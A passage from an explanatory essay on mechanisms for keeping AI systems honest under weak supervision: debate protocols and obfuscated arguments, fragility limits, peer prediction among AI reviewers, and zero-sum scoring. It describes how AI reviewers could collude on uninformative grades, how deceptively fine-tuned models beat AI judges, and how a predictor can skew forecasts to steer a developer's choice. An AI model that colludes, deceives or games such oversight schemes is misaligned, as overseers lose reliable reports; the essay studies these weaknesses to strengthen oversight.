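An honest Alice must also be able to win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues guarantee this only if her argument is *ρ-stable*, meaning that if each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε.

Suppose that a claim is true, ρ is 4 and there is one split. The opening reward is then 1/16, the stake after the split is 1/4, and the final stake is 1. Bob lies and puts the claim at 50%, which saves him half the opening reward, or 1/32. Alice says that his estimate is too low, and he has two options:

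- He can give accurate probabilities for the sub-claims. The claim then comes out true, and Alice earns ¼ × (1 − 0.5) = 1/8.
- He can shade those probabilities so that the claim still comes out true only half the time. Because the argument is stable, he must then be wrong by at least 1/8 about some sub-claim. Alice picks that one, and the judge's answer earns her at least 1/8.

Either way, Bob loses at least four times as much by lying as he saves. The same calculation works for any number of splits, and it shows that an honest Alice averages at least 1/ρ^(d+1) whatever strategy Bob uses.

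This fails without stability. Suppose the huge number is prime, so that all of Alice's sub-claims are true. Her conclusion would be overturned if one sub-claim in ten were false, so her argument isn't 4-stable. Bob can lie by giving the same estimates as before, 0%, 90%, 99% and 99.9%. These estimates are consistent with one another, so Alice earns nothing until the final round, where she earns 0.001 from the judge's answer. If Bob were honest, she would get the opening reward of 1/256, or about 0.004, so he does better by lying.

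Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore describe stability as a requirement for usefulness, not safety. Without it, Bob can still defeat false claims, but an honest Alice may be unable to establish true ones. She can often make an argument stable by supporting each claim with several independent pieces of evidence and taking a vote. This adds a safety requirement, because the evidence has to be independent and the protocol doesn't check that it is. For example, five test suites that share a bug would all pass the same broken code.

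### An average guarantee that depends on the order of play

Bob's estimates only have to withstand Alice's bets on average over many questions. Suppose 700 of 1,000 claims are true, but neither debater can tell which. Bob can give every claim a 70% probability of being true. He is off by 30 percentage points on every true claim and by 70 on every false one, but Alice can't profit from these errors without knowing which claims are true. The payoffs reward correct answers on average, but the judge can't use them to tell who is right about a particular claim.

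Bob's estimates also suit one particular strategy of Alice's. If she changes how she bets or which sub-claims she pursues, she may be able to exploit errors in his old estimates. The guarantee therefore applies only to a Stackelberg equilibrium in which Alice commits to her strategy first.

In every such equilibrium, Alice answers more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly, which is more than 95% when ε is 1%. But with ρ = 4 and five splits, the theorem allows Alice's argument to be unstable on no more than about one question in 400,000. The same limit applies to questions with sub-claims that she can't solve. The limit is this strict because Alice earns only 1/4,096 on a good question and can lose about 1 on a bad one.

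### Did this settle the problem of obfuscated arguments?

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) summarised the protocol for the Alignment Forum in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, and Beth Barnes, who with Christiano had named the obfuscated arguments problem, replied in the comments. She admired the technical work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem. A solution has to reject obfuscated arguments without also rejecting honest ones that look the same, and she said the new protocol doesn't solve her original examples.

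The factoring example supports her. Bob can give the same four estimates whether the number is prime or not, and he can use them to defeat the honest argument as well as the false one.

Barnes saw two reasons for hope. The first was that obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, perhaps because debaters can usually find a short and stable argument for whatever they know. But she thought this idea had easy counterexamples, such as a model that has learned to translate a language without seeing any translated text. The second was that someone might design a protocol that can tell whether the debaters would know which branch of an argument contained a flaw.

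Irving agreed with her. He said UK AISI hoped to see more debate experiments with people, and to build datasets that test for obfuscated arguments, because later experiments had been too weak to detect them. The post leaves open whether most questions have stable arguments. Jacob Pfau, who has written with Irving about debate, suggested that the result should still be significant news to most people who knew about obfuscation. That seems fair if they had feared that a judge would believe obfuscated lies, but it doesn't answer Barnes, who worried that a cautious judge would reject true claims.

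Another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the guarantee holds only if Bob knows what Alice knows. A developer could try to ensure this by using similar models and letting Bob see Alice's reasoning or context. If Alice is a much stronger model, she may find arguments that Bob can't defend against.

### Rejecting fragile arguments

In 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol that needs no such condition. Bob doesn't estimate anything, and he doesn't have to know whether any of Alice's sub-claims are true. The developer fixes the number of splits, d, and a limit on fragility, ρ:

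1. Alice answers the main question.
2. She splits it into q sub-claims and says which of them are true. If the agreed rule doesn't turn these answers into her main answer, she loses.
3. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in the sub-claims. If the sensitivity is above ρ, she loses.
4. If she passes, the same calculation gives each sub-claim a weight. Bob picks one at random, with probabilities in proportion to the weights.
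5. Alice has to defend her answer to that sub-claim by splitting it in the same way.
6. After d splits, a human judge answers the sub-claim that is left. Alice wins if her answer matches the judge's.

The rule has to be simple, and people must be able to see that right answers to the sub-claims would settle the main claim. If a split doesn't clearly meet this standard, Alice loses.

Suppose Alice's social-science study depends on a statistical assumption, and everyone agrees to accept the assumption if most of the 99 published papers on the subject support it. A paper counts only if it is correct. Alice says that 66 papers support the assumption. If she is wrong that most do, then at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. In that case, Bob has at least a 17 in 66 chance (26%) of picking a false claim if he chooses one of the 66 at random.

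If Alice says that 50 papers support her position, one false claim about a paper is enough to overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. With ρ set to 4, Alice loses at once for relying on such a fragile argument.

### Measuring fragility

Bob's measure is called *fractional block sensitivity*. A *sensitive block* is a set of sub-claims that would reverse the conclusion if Alice's answers to exactly those sub-claims were wrong. When she says that 66 papers support the assumption, any 17 of those papers form a sensitive block.

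The definition is a linear program, which means finding the largest or smallest value of a sum under constraints that are also sums. Give each sensitive block B a weight w_B of at least 0. Then:

- **Maximise** the sum of w_B over all sensitive blocks.
- **Constraint:** for each sub-claim, the weights of the blocks that contain it add up to at most 1.

The maximum is the fractional block sensitivity. Every linear program has a partner, called its dual, with the same optimal value. Here the dual puts a weight t_i of at least 0 on each sub-claim i:

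- **Minimise** the sum of t_i over all sub-claims.
- **Constraint:** in each sensitive block, the weights of the sub-claims add up to at least 1.

To solve the first program for the 66 papers, we can arrange them in a circle and take the 66 blocks of 17 neighbours. Each paper is in 17 of these blocks, so each block can have a weight of 1/17, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9. For the dual, we can give each paper a weight of 1/17. Every sensitive block includes at least 17 papers, so its weight is at least 1, and the total is again 66/17. The total for a solution of the first program can never exceed the total for a solution of the dual, so both solutions are optimal.

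With 50 papers, each paper is a sensitive block by itself and can have a weight of 1, so the sensitivity is 50. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that an argument's sensitivity equals the smallest ρ for which it is ρ-stable, so the two protocols handle the same class of arguments.

Bob's weights don't have to be equal. Suppose a drug works if the main trial and at least two of three replications are sound, and Alice says that all four studies are sound. The dual gives the trial a weight of 1 and each replication a weight of ½, for a total of 2.5. Bob therefore checks the trial 40% of the time and each replication 20% of the time. If the trial is unsound, or if any two replications are, he has at least a 40% chance of picking an unsound study. If he picked among the four studies with equal probability, he would have only a 25% chance of catching an unsound trial.

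Symmetry makes the majority rule easy to solve. A more complicated rule may have up to 2^q − 1 sensitive blocks, each adding a constraint to the dual, so Bob's calculation may be practical only when there are few sub-claims or the rule has a simple structure.

### Why a false answer is risky

Suppose Alice's main answer is wrong and she passes both checks. Li and colleagues prove that Bob's draw has at least a 1/ρ chance of landing on another wrong answer:

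1. Alice must have answered at least one sub-claim wrongly. If all her answers were right, the rule would have given the right main answer.
2. Her wrong answers form a sensitive block, because correcting exactly those answers would change the conclusion to the right one.
3. The weights t_i on that block add up to at least 1, by the constraint in the dual.
4. All the weights together add up to at most ρ, because she passed the sensitivity check. Bob picks in proportion to the weights, so he lands in the block with a probability of at least 1/ρ.

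If he does, Alice has to defend a wrong answer in the next round, and the same reasoning applies. After d splits, the probability that she faces the judge with a wrong answer, or has already lost, is at least (1/ρ)^d.

The proof assumes nothing about how clever Alice is or whether anyone knows where her mistakes are, so an obfuscated argument gives her no special advantage. The proof also applies to each question separately, whereas Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in their work on prover-estimator debate, had thought that it would probably be necessary to average over questions.

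However, a single run may offer little protection. With ρ = 4 and five splits, the guaranteed chance of catching a false answer is 1 in 1,024. Raising it to 99% takes about 4,700 runs, each needing at most one human judgment. By comparison, if each split has 99 sub-claims, the full tree has 99⁵, or about 9.5 billion, final sub-claims. The author in our earlier game stops lying once the chance of being caught passes 25%, which takes about 295 runs.

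Stronger evidence is cheaper to check. If Alice splits every claim into 99 papers and makes the same kind of majority claim at each of the five levels, the numbers are:

| Papers that Alice says support the claim | False ones needed to flip the majority | Sensitivity | Runs for a 99% chance of catching a false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | About 1.4 billion |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | About 4,100 |
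| 80 | 31 | 2.6 | About 520 |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | About 140 |

Splitting an argument into parts saves no work if every step has to be right. Suppose Alice defends a proof with a million steps by halving it 20 times. An error in either half makes the proof fail, so each split has a sensitivity of 2, and over 20 splits this multiplies to 2²⁰, or about a million. Bob's chance of finding a single wrong step is therefore the same as if he had picked a step at random. Barnes had made a similar point about prover-estimator debate, where the stability condition excludes arguments in which errors accumulate.

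A long series of runs also leaves very little room for honest disagreement. If Alice and the judge disagree about one final sub-claim in 1,000, an honest Alice will lose at least one of 4,700 runs about 99% of the time. A developer could ignore occasional losses, but an honest Alice would then lose about as often (1 run in 1,000) as the theorem guarantees a liar will (1 in 1,024). The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that each question has one fixed human answer and that Alice knows it.

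### Is honesty really a dominant strategy?

Li and colleagues say that following the protocol honestly and correctly is a dominant strategy for both debaters. For Alice, this is right if she can solve every sub-claim and can find a way to split the question that stays within the limit ρ at every level. An honest Alice then wins for certain, whatever Bob does, so no other strategy can do better. Lying can still do as well as honesty, because she would also win with a wrong answer if Bob never picked a false sub-claim.

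If no stable argument exists, honesty can be the worst strategy. Suppose 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, there is only one split, and ρ is 4. If Alice truthfully says 50, her argument fails the sensitivity check and she loses. The smallest number that passes is 66. If she says 66, falsely counting 16 papers that don't support the assumption, she wins whenever Bob picks one of the 50 true claims, which happens 76% of the time.

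Alice would do almost as well arguing for the wrong conclusion. The other 49 papers don't support the assumption, and if she claims there are 66 of them, she wins 74% of the time. With repeated runs, either exaggeration almost always loses, but an honest Alice still loses every run. So the judge is unlikely to accept a false answer but can't get a true one either. Letting Alice decline to answer might help, although the published protocol makes her say yes or no.

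The claim is harder to defend for Bob's strategy. Suppose Alice falsely says that 8,051 is prime and defends this by repeatedly halving the range of possible factors. The two halves have equal weight, so Bob's prescribed strategy is to toss a coin at each split. After seven splits, he may have only a 1 in 128 chance of reaching the range that contains 83. A Bob who knows that 8,051 is 83 × 97 can choose the half containing 83 at each split and win every time. The prescribed strategy does worse than this alternative, so it isn't dominant in the usual sense.

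It is a *maximin* strategy, meaning it secures the best worst-case result when Bob knows nothing about where the errors are. Li and colleagues show that whatever probabilities Bob uses to pick a sub-claim, there is a sensitive block that he hits with probability at most 1 divided by the argument's sensitivity, so no other way of picking can guarantee him more in a single round. Repetition also reduces the advantage of knowing where the flaw is. Once Bob has a 99% chance of catching a wrong main answer, that knowledge can add at most one percentage point.

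Letting Bob use what he knows can't hurt an honest Alice who meets both conditions, because she wins whatever Bob does. But it can hurt Bob if he is wrong. If he is convinced that the factor is in the lower half of the range, he will choose that half every time and never catch Alice in a lie. If Alice is right and honest, all of Bob's strategies do equally well, so he has no reason to follow the prescribed one.

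A developer could avoid relying on Bob's incentives by replacing him with an ordinary program, since his prescribed part is just a calculation and a random draw. Alice would then face a random audit with known odds. If she can solve the sub-claims and split them stably, a truthful main answer strictly beats a false one, though only by a small margin. The second AI would no longer be necessary, except perhaps to help people judge whether a split is valid.

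In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) remove the second AI. They point out that debate assumes two equally capable models, one of them truthful, which may be unrealistic. In one of their settings, a single model proves the result of a long calculation to a verifier. The calculation relies on many human judgments, and its result has to be *robust*, meaning that it stays the same if a small fraction ε of the human answers change. The model commits to its record of questions and answers so that it can't alter them later, and the verifier rechecks a sample. In their most efficient protocol for this setting, the sample size grows only in proportion to 1/ε.

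Robustness in this sense is a special case of low fractional block sensitivity in which all the answers have equal weight. But Li and colleagues explain that the two approaches suit different problems. Chen and colleagues' method requires the whole calculation to be fixed in advance, while in the debate protocol Alice can decide how to split each claim when she reaches it.

### Could another protocol do much better?

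Li and colleagues also prove that any protocol of this kind needs a number of human judgments roughly proportional to ρ^d. This holds even when Bob is honest and works with the judge, both of them see the complete tree of sub-claims at once, and they can question Alice as much as they like.

A single split shows the idea of the proof. Say Alice claims that 66 papers support the assumption, and the checker has time to look up one. However the checker chooses, some set of 17 papers has at most a 17/66 chance of including the one it looks up. If the human answers for only those 17 papers were different, the majority would flip, but the checker would usually miss the change. In a deeper tree, the proof repeats this inside the argument for each of the 17 papers, so each level divides the chance of noticing by at least ρ.

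As a result, if every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker that asks for m human judgments can miss a change that reverses the conclusion, because the change alters its probability of accepting Alice's answer by at most m/ρ^d. To be right 99% of the time both with and without the change, the checker needs at least 0.98 × ρ^d judgments. With ρ = 4 and five splits, this is about 1,000 judgments, compared with the 4,700 runs of the actual protocol.

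This total includes any judgments that Bob looks up while searching for the flaw. The judge's own share can be far smaller if the debaters do the searching. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts only how many bits of a debate the judge has to inspect. If a circuit with a million logic gates could compute the answer, the judge needs to inspect only about 23 bits. Doubly-efficient debate could similarly reduce the human judgments to one, but the debaters would have to work through the entire tree.

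The lower bound depends on treating human judgment as a *black box*, so that the only way to learn what a person would say about a sub-claim is to ask. It also assumes that the final sub-claims are all different questions. The checker might need fewer human answers if they follow a pattern it can exploit. Chen and colleagues show that in an extreme case, where the source of answers is a *low-degree polynomial*, their verifier needs only one query. Such a formula's values at some points constrain its values everywhere else. They suggest using this approach for databases, which a standard method can convert into that form. Nobody has shown that human judgment has such a structure, and Li and colleagues think it implausible that a protocol could "read the code" behind it.

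They also suggest using Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, which the lower bound doesn't account for. In the debate about 8,051, his knowledge of the factors helped far more than any sampling scheme would have. A protocol could accept more fragile arguments whenever Bob can spot their flaws. But if he fails to find one, the judge needs some way to tell whether the argument is sound or Bob doesn't know where to look, which is the distinction Barnes asked for.

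## Can AIs that grade one another be kept honest without a reliable judge?

Every debate protocol so far has needed a judge who can answer at least one small question correctly. In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction, which needs no such judge because it rewards reviewers whose reports help predict other reviewers' reports.

### How agreement can reward honesty

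Suppose 100 AI reviewers read the same piece of code, and each privately finds it sound or faulty. That finding is the reviewer's *private signal*. The reviewers also share a *common prior*: they agree on how likely each signal is and how the signals are correlated. Each reviewer has a two-thirds chance of finding the code sound. A reviewer that finds it sound expects 80% of the others to agree, while a reviewer that finds a fault expects 60% of the others to have found one too. The numbers come from *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (Han and Tao, 2025), but the code example does not.

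The developer turns each report into a forecast. "Sound" becomes a forecast that a peer will say "sound" with probability 80%, and "faulty" becomes a forecast that a peer will say "faulty" with probability 60%. The developer then grades the forecast against what each peer said, using a *proper scoring rule*, which gives forecasters their best average score when they state their true beliefs. Han and Tao use the Brier rule, which doubles the probability given to what happened and subtracts the sum of the squares of all the probabilities. If both reviewers say "sound", each earns 2 × 0.8 − (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.92.

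| | Peer says "sound" | Peer says "faulty" |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer says "sound" | 0.92 | −0.28 |
| Reviewer says "faulty" | 0.28 | 0.68 |

If the other reviewers are honest, a reviewer who has found a fault has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 0.68 + 0.4 × 0.28 = 0.52 for reporting it and 0.20 for hiding it. A reviewer who found the code sound expects 0.68 for saying so and 0.36 for inventing a fault. Honesty by everyone is therefore an equilibrium, because a reviewer who lies while the others are honest expects a lower payoff.

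This works only if what one grader sees carries information about what the other graders see. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes a scheme for eliciting honest grades that did not meet this condition. The scheme scored each grader against a figure statistically independent of what that grader had seen, so grading honestly could score no higher than giving the same grade every time.

### Agreeing without reading

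If all 100 reviewers say "sound" without opening the file, each gets a reward of 0.92, the largest number in the table, while honest reviewers average only 0.627. A lone reviewer who reported a fault would get 0.28, so no reviewer gains by dissenting alone. Calling everything faulty is also an equilibrium, and its reward of 0.68 is also higher than the honest average.

Deleting dominated strategies can't remove these equilibria, because "always say sound" is the best reply to peers who do the same. A reviewer that has found a fault will report it as long as it expects fewer than a third of its peers to say "sound" automatically. At exactly a third, reporting the fault and saying "sound" both earn 0.44.

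Han and Tao calculate how many reviewers must conspire before they gain by it. Suppose 40 of the 100 agree in advance to say "sound" and the rest stay honest. A conspirator earns 0.92 from each fellow conspirator and an average of 0.52 from each honest reviewer, or about 0.68 overall, which is more than the 0.627 from telling the truth. By their theorem, a group needs at least 28 members to gain by conspiring.

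More cautious conspirators might refuse any plan that could leave them worse off once they had read the code. In the group of 40, a member who finds a fault expects about 0.48 under the plan, versus 0.52 if all 100 reviewers were honest, so cautious members would refuse it. Truth-telling withstands groups of up to 44 cautious reviewers. A logarithmic scoring rule raises the limit for ordinary conspirators slightly, from 27 to 28.

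The limit grows in proportion to the pool of reviewers, so a developer using human reviewers can make conspiracy impractical by recruiting more of them. Adding reviewers is much less reassuring when they are AI systems, because a hundred copies of one model may all settle on the same low-effort strategy without communicating, which would amount to a 100-member conspiracy from the start.

Some mechanisms weaken gradually as a coalition grows, with no sharp limit. In *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction* (2026), reporters estimate a quantity, and a coalition tries to inflate the result by adding the same amount to all its reports. This lowers the coalition's peer scores by a penalty that shrinks as the coalition grows and vanishes only when everyone in the network joins. But the penalty deters a coalition only if it exceeds what the inflated result is worth to its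 members.

### Making empty agreement worthless

A developer can spot reviewers who always say "sound" by comparing their reports over several tasks. For two honest reviewers, Alice and Bob, the shares of each pair of reports are:

| | Bob says "sound" | Bob says "faulty" |
|---|---|---|
| Alice says "sound" | 53.3% | 13.3% |
| Alice says "faulty" | 13.3% | 20% |

The *determinant* of this table is the product of the two agreeing shares minus the product of the two disagreeing ones, or 0.533 × 0.2 − 0.133 × 0.133 ≈ 0.089. If Alice always says "sound", her second row is all zeros, so the determinant is zero.

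*Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (Kong, 2019) proposes a payment that is, on average, proportional to the square of this determinant. If Alice hides one fault in five, chosen at random, she multiplies the determinant by 0.8 and loses 36% of her average pay. Bob's distortions multiply the determinant by a separate factor that she can't affect, so her best policy is the same whatever he does. If his reports carry no information, her average pay is zero whatever she reports.

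Alice therefore has a dominant strategy, which she can find without any beliefs about Bob. Kong's *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) calls a mechanism *dominantly truthful* if honesty maximises a participant's expected payment whatever strategies the others use, and pays strictly more than uninformative reporting when the others are honest. Kong's mechanism works without knowledge of the prior and requires few tasks. Aznag, Bowers and colleagues prove in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) that no useful payment rule of this general type can work with three or fewer pairs of reports. With four or five pairs and two possible answers, Kong's rule is the only one that works, apart from rescaled versions of it.

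The guarantee has two important gaps. One is that swapping the labels earns the same payment as reporting honestly. If Alice calls all sound code faulty and all faulty code sound, the determinant changes sign but its square stays the same. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) applies these payments to language models and concludes that truth-telling is dominant, but its proof also allows swapped labels to tie with honest ones.

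A developer can close this gap by fixing in advance which reports count as agreeing. *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (Robertson, 2026) gives an example in which two workers see the same coin flip and one reverses all its reports. The reversal lowers the payoff from 1.25 to 0.75 under a fixed rule that rewards matching reports, but leaves it at 1.25 under a rule that adapts to whatever pattern the reports show.

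The other gap is that Kong assumes each participant uses the same strategy on every task, so the theorem doesn't cover a model that chooses which fault to hide. It does cover a model that hides one fault in a thousand at random, but that model would lose only about 0.2% of its reward.

### Two meanings of "dominance"

Kong's theorem also concerns average pay, and an agent may care about something else, such as whether its score clears a bar. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, show how this can undo a truthful mechanism. One of their examples is the peer truth serum, which pays more for agreement on rarer answers. With the numbers used here, a match on "sound" pays 1.5 and a match on "faulty" pays 3:

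| | Chance of earning 3 | Chance of earning 1.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reviewer | 20% | 53% | 1.4 |
| Reviewer who always says "faulty" | 33% | 0% | 1.0 |

Honesty has the better average, but a reviewer who gets a bonus only for scoring 3 should call everything faulty.

Zhang and colleagues therefore require *stochastic dominance*, which means that for any given score, an honest reviewer must be at least as likely as a dishonest one to reach or exceed it. Honesty is then the best strategy for every agent that prefers higher scores, no matter how much more it values one score than another.

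This is not a dominant strategy, because the definition assumes that the peer tells the truth. A dominant strategy is best against every opponent, while stochastic dominance means only that honesty is best against an honest opponent, however scores are valued, as long as higher scores are valued more. With the numbers used here, awarding 1 point for each match and 0 otherwise meets the definition, but everyone also gets full marks if everyone always says "sound".

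Zhang and colleagues can turn the score from any truthful mechanism with bounded scores into the probability of winning a lottery with a fixed prize. In the example, honesty would win the prize 47% of the time (1.4 out of a possible 3) and "always faulty" would win it 33% of the time. Because there are only two outcomes, every agent prefers the better odds. But when the score is simple agreement over 100 questions, the lottery adds enough noise to make it ten times less sensitive to a reviewer's effort, relative to its random variation. Running a separate lottery for each group of questions recovers some of that sensitivity.

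Their own *enforced agreement* mechanism avoids the lottery. It sets a quota for each answer. If a reviewer says "faulty" more often than the quota allows, the mechanism changes randomly chosen "faulty" answers to "sound" until the quota is met, then counts matches. The mechanism is stochastically dominant when there are two possible answers and finding a fault makes it more likely that the peer found one. The proof fails with three or more possible answers.

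### Peer prediction for language models

Language models usually write paragraphs, which don't fit into a small table. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use another model, called the *expert*, to compare them:

1. Several models, the participants, answer the same question.
2. The expert estimates how probable Bob's answer is without seeing Alice's.
3. It estimates this again after reading Alice's answer.
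4. Alice earns the logarithm of the second probability minus the logarithm of the first.

If her answer raises the expert's estimate from 1% to 4%, she earns about 1.4. If it misleads the expert and lowers the estimate to 0.5%, she loses about 0.7. The participants take turns in each role. The expert can be much weaker than the participants because it only has to predict an answer, not judge which answer is right.

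Their first theorem assumes a common prior. Under that assumption, honesty by all participants and experts is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher reward. Alice's average reward equals the *mutual information* between her answer and Bob's, which measures how much one reveals about the other. She can't increase it by distorting her answer. In the code example, honest reviewers would average about 0.079, and reviewers who always say "sound" would get zero. Laziness no longer brings a higher reward than honesty, but it is still an equilibrium because nobody can help to predict an answer that never varies.

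The proof about rewards covers only the participants. The expert's reward is higher when answers are easier to predict, so it is highest when everyone always gives the same answer. This didn't affect the experiments because they didn't train the experts on that reward, but Qiu and colleagues suggest doing so if even weak models become untrustworthy.

#### When the models disagree

The second theorem does not assume a common prior. Each participant and each expert may have its own beliefs about how answers are distributed, drawn independently from the same population of possible beliefs. If the pool is large enough, honesty is an approximate equilibrium, meaning that nobody expects to gain more than a small amount ε by lying when everyone else is honest. Because the score averages over many experts, a lie tailored to fool one of them gains little.

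The theorem requires the number of participants and the number of experts each to be at least

16(I + L)/ε × log((I + L)/ε + |A|/δ).

|A| is the number of possible answers, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. L limits how far two agents can disagree about the probability of an answer, and I limits how strongly any agent believes two participants' answers are related. Both are on a logarithmic scale, so L = 1 means two agents' probabilities for an answer differ by at most a factor of about 2.7.

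Honest reviewers earned only 0.079 in the code example, so ε has to be well below that for the guarantee to be meaningful. With ε = 0.01, δ = 5%, two possible answers and I = L = 1, the formula requires about 17,500 participants and as many experts. If the answers are instead free text of up to 1,024 characters, and the other values stay the same, it requires about 16 million of each. The proof also contains a term that grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, so the true requirement may be larger. These are worst-case figures, and smaller pools might be enough, but the theorem guarantees nothing for a pool of four or five models.

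It tolerates some mistaken beliefs and not others:

| What Alice believes | Does the theorem cover it? |
|---|---|
| 90% of participants will say "sound", when Bob expects 60% | Yes, if the disagreement stays within the limit L |
| The others' beliefs are more alike, or more varied, than they are | Yes, because her choice depends only on her own picture of their beliefs |
| Nobody could possibly say "faulty", when Bob thinks somebody might | No, because the ratio between their probabilities has no limit |
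| All the experts share a blind spot that the participants lack | No, because experts and participants must come from one population |
| The other participants are lying or colluding | No, because honesty is a best reply only to honesty |

Qiu and colleagues give two situations in which the limits hold. In the first, every agent gives every option at least some minimum chance, such as 1%. In the second, all participants are unsure of the answer and certain that the others are unsure too. The theorem allows for many mistakes about ability, because beliefs about how often Bob is right are part of the prior, but it doesn't cover cases where Alice thinks Bob has a different goal and will answer falsely.

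#### What the experiments found

In the main training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer those with high peer-prediction scores over those with low ones. The only expert was a model with 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth the size of the Llama model. The questions came from a set of 37,079 across 85 subjects. The peer-prediction training never used the correct answers, but it recovered most of the accuracy lost in the deceptive fine-tuning and did better than training on the verdicts of an ordinary AI judge with 7 billion parameters.

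This is encouraging, but the theorems don't fully explain it. The pool had four participants and one expert. Training also kept only the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each question, so an answer's rank mattered, not its average score. Zhang and colleagues warn that honesty on average may not be enough under this kind of reward.

Qiu and colleagues found that the scores were more useful for telling honest participants from deceptive ones when the expert was weaker relative to the participants, including at size ratios above 100 to 1. Ordinary AI judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. The proposed explanation for why weaker experts help is that a capable expert can often predict Bob's answer without Alice's, while a weak expert relies on hers, so her honesty affects its prediction more. The pattern also held for a model that had learned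 to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback, without being told to deceive.

On individual questions, the signal is much weaker. When an honest and a deceptive copy of one model answered the same question, the honest copy scored higher between 44% and 81% of the time, depending on the models. A coin toss would give 50%. The scores also tracked correctness unevenly:

| Size of expert or judge | Correlation with correctness, peer prediction | Correlation with correctness, AI judge |
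|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 500 million | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues point out that such correlations are low partly because an answer is either right or wrong while a score varies continuously. Averaged over whole subjects, the correlation was about 0.8 in mathematics, but close to zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. With the largest expert, peer prediction favoured wrong answers, so a developer has to choose the expert carefully. Qiu and colleagues suggest trying several experts on a small set of questions with known answers, though the method was supposed to replace such ground truth.

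The theorems cover one participant lying alone. The experiments tested groups of four with one, two or three deceivers. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceiver scored worse than the honest models, but two or three scored better. With a 360-million-parameter expert, the honest models still scored better against two deceivers, but results were mixed against three. The deceivers were following a prompt and not planning together, so deceivers that coordinated could be harder to resist.

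### Competing predictions

Reviewers in peer prediction can collude because agreeing on an uninformative answer may raise everyone's score. Zero-sum scoring removes that incentive for the group as a whole, since the total score never changes. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) applies zero-sum scoring to a case where someone chooses among options and the outcome is eventually observed, but only for the chosen option.

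Suppose a developer can make one of two repairs. The first works 50% of the time and the second 25%. An AI predicts the results, the developer picks the repair that looks better, and the AI's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result. If the AI is honest, the developer picks the first repair, and the AI averages −0.69. But if it claims that the first repair works only 20% of the time, the developer picks the second, whose result is easier to predict, and the AI averages a higher score of −0.56. Hudson describes a 2010 theorem by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can fix this for a single predictor if the developer always picks the option that looks best.

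Hudson adds a second predictor and rewards each with its own score minus the other's. The developer uses the more favourable prediction for each repair. If Alice says 20% and Bob honestly says 50%, the developer still picks the first repair. Alice's forecast now scores −0.92 on average and Bob's scores −0.69, so she loses 0.22. Steering the developer towards a repair whose outcome is easier to predict wouldn't help her either, because it would raise Bob's score too.

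In every equilibrium of this game, the developer takes the best action and both predictors are honest about it. Hudson proves that among rules that treat all outcomes alike and both predictors alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this. For actions the developer doesn't take, honesty is only weakly optimal, because those predictions never affect a score. The developer could strictly reward honesty about every action by always choosing one on which the predictors disagree, but then the slightest error would make the choice arbitrary.

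The proofs assume that all the predictors know the same true probabilities. They don't establish whether Alice will reveal a danger that Bob doesn't know about. The developer also has to follow the decision rule, and somebody has to observe the result.

Hudson tested the idea with small neural networks in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. Networks trained on their own accuracy learned to steer the decision-maker, and their predictions across all actions improved at first and then got worse. With zero-sum training, accuracy and the decision-maker's results both kept rising. Zero-sum training between two slightly different versions of a network also removed manipulation the network had already learned, and did so faster than taking away the incentive to manipulate.

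### A worker, a critic and no peers

Robertson's mechanism replaces the peers with repeated runs of one model, the worker. A second model, the critic, decides which of the worker's answers count as the same. One version works like this:

1. The worker answers a randomly chosen task.
2. An independent copy of the worker answers the same task. If the critic says that the answers don't match, the payment is −1 and the procedure stops.
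3. If they match, copies of the worker answer new random tasks until one of them gives an answer that matches the first.
4. The payment is the number of new tasks this took, minus 1.

Suppose half of all code is faulty. A worker that always classifies it correctly passes step 2 every time and then waits two tasks on average for a match, so it earns 1 on average. A worker that always says "sound" gets a match on the first new task and earns 0. A worker that guesses fails step 2 half the time and earns 1 on average the other half, so its overall average is also 0.

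The worker and critic receive the same payment, which on average measures how much the worker's answers, as grouped by the critic, reveal about the task. If the worker blurs its answers or the critic lumps different ones together, the payment can't rise and may fall. Robertson proves that a truthful worker and a critic suited to it jointly earn the highest possible payment, and that neither gains by changing its strategy alone.

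The proof assumes that the copies answer independently, that each model follows a fixed strategy that ignores what happened earlier in the procedure, and that the set of possible answers is finite. The number of runs is random and has no upper limit, although with two kinds of answer this version needs at most four runs on average, including the first.

This critic has no reason to expose the worker, because lowering the worker's payment lowers its own. The payment also doesn't depend on whether the answers are true. Robertson's worker has a fixed way of producing answers and can only report or distort them, but training could change how it produces answers. A worker that learned to copy the question instead of answering it would reveal everything about the task and earn the maximum payment.

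## What if the AIs want something other than to win?

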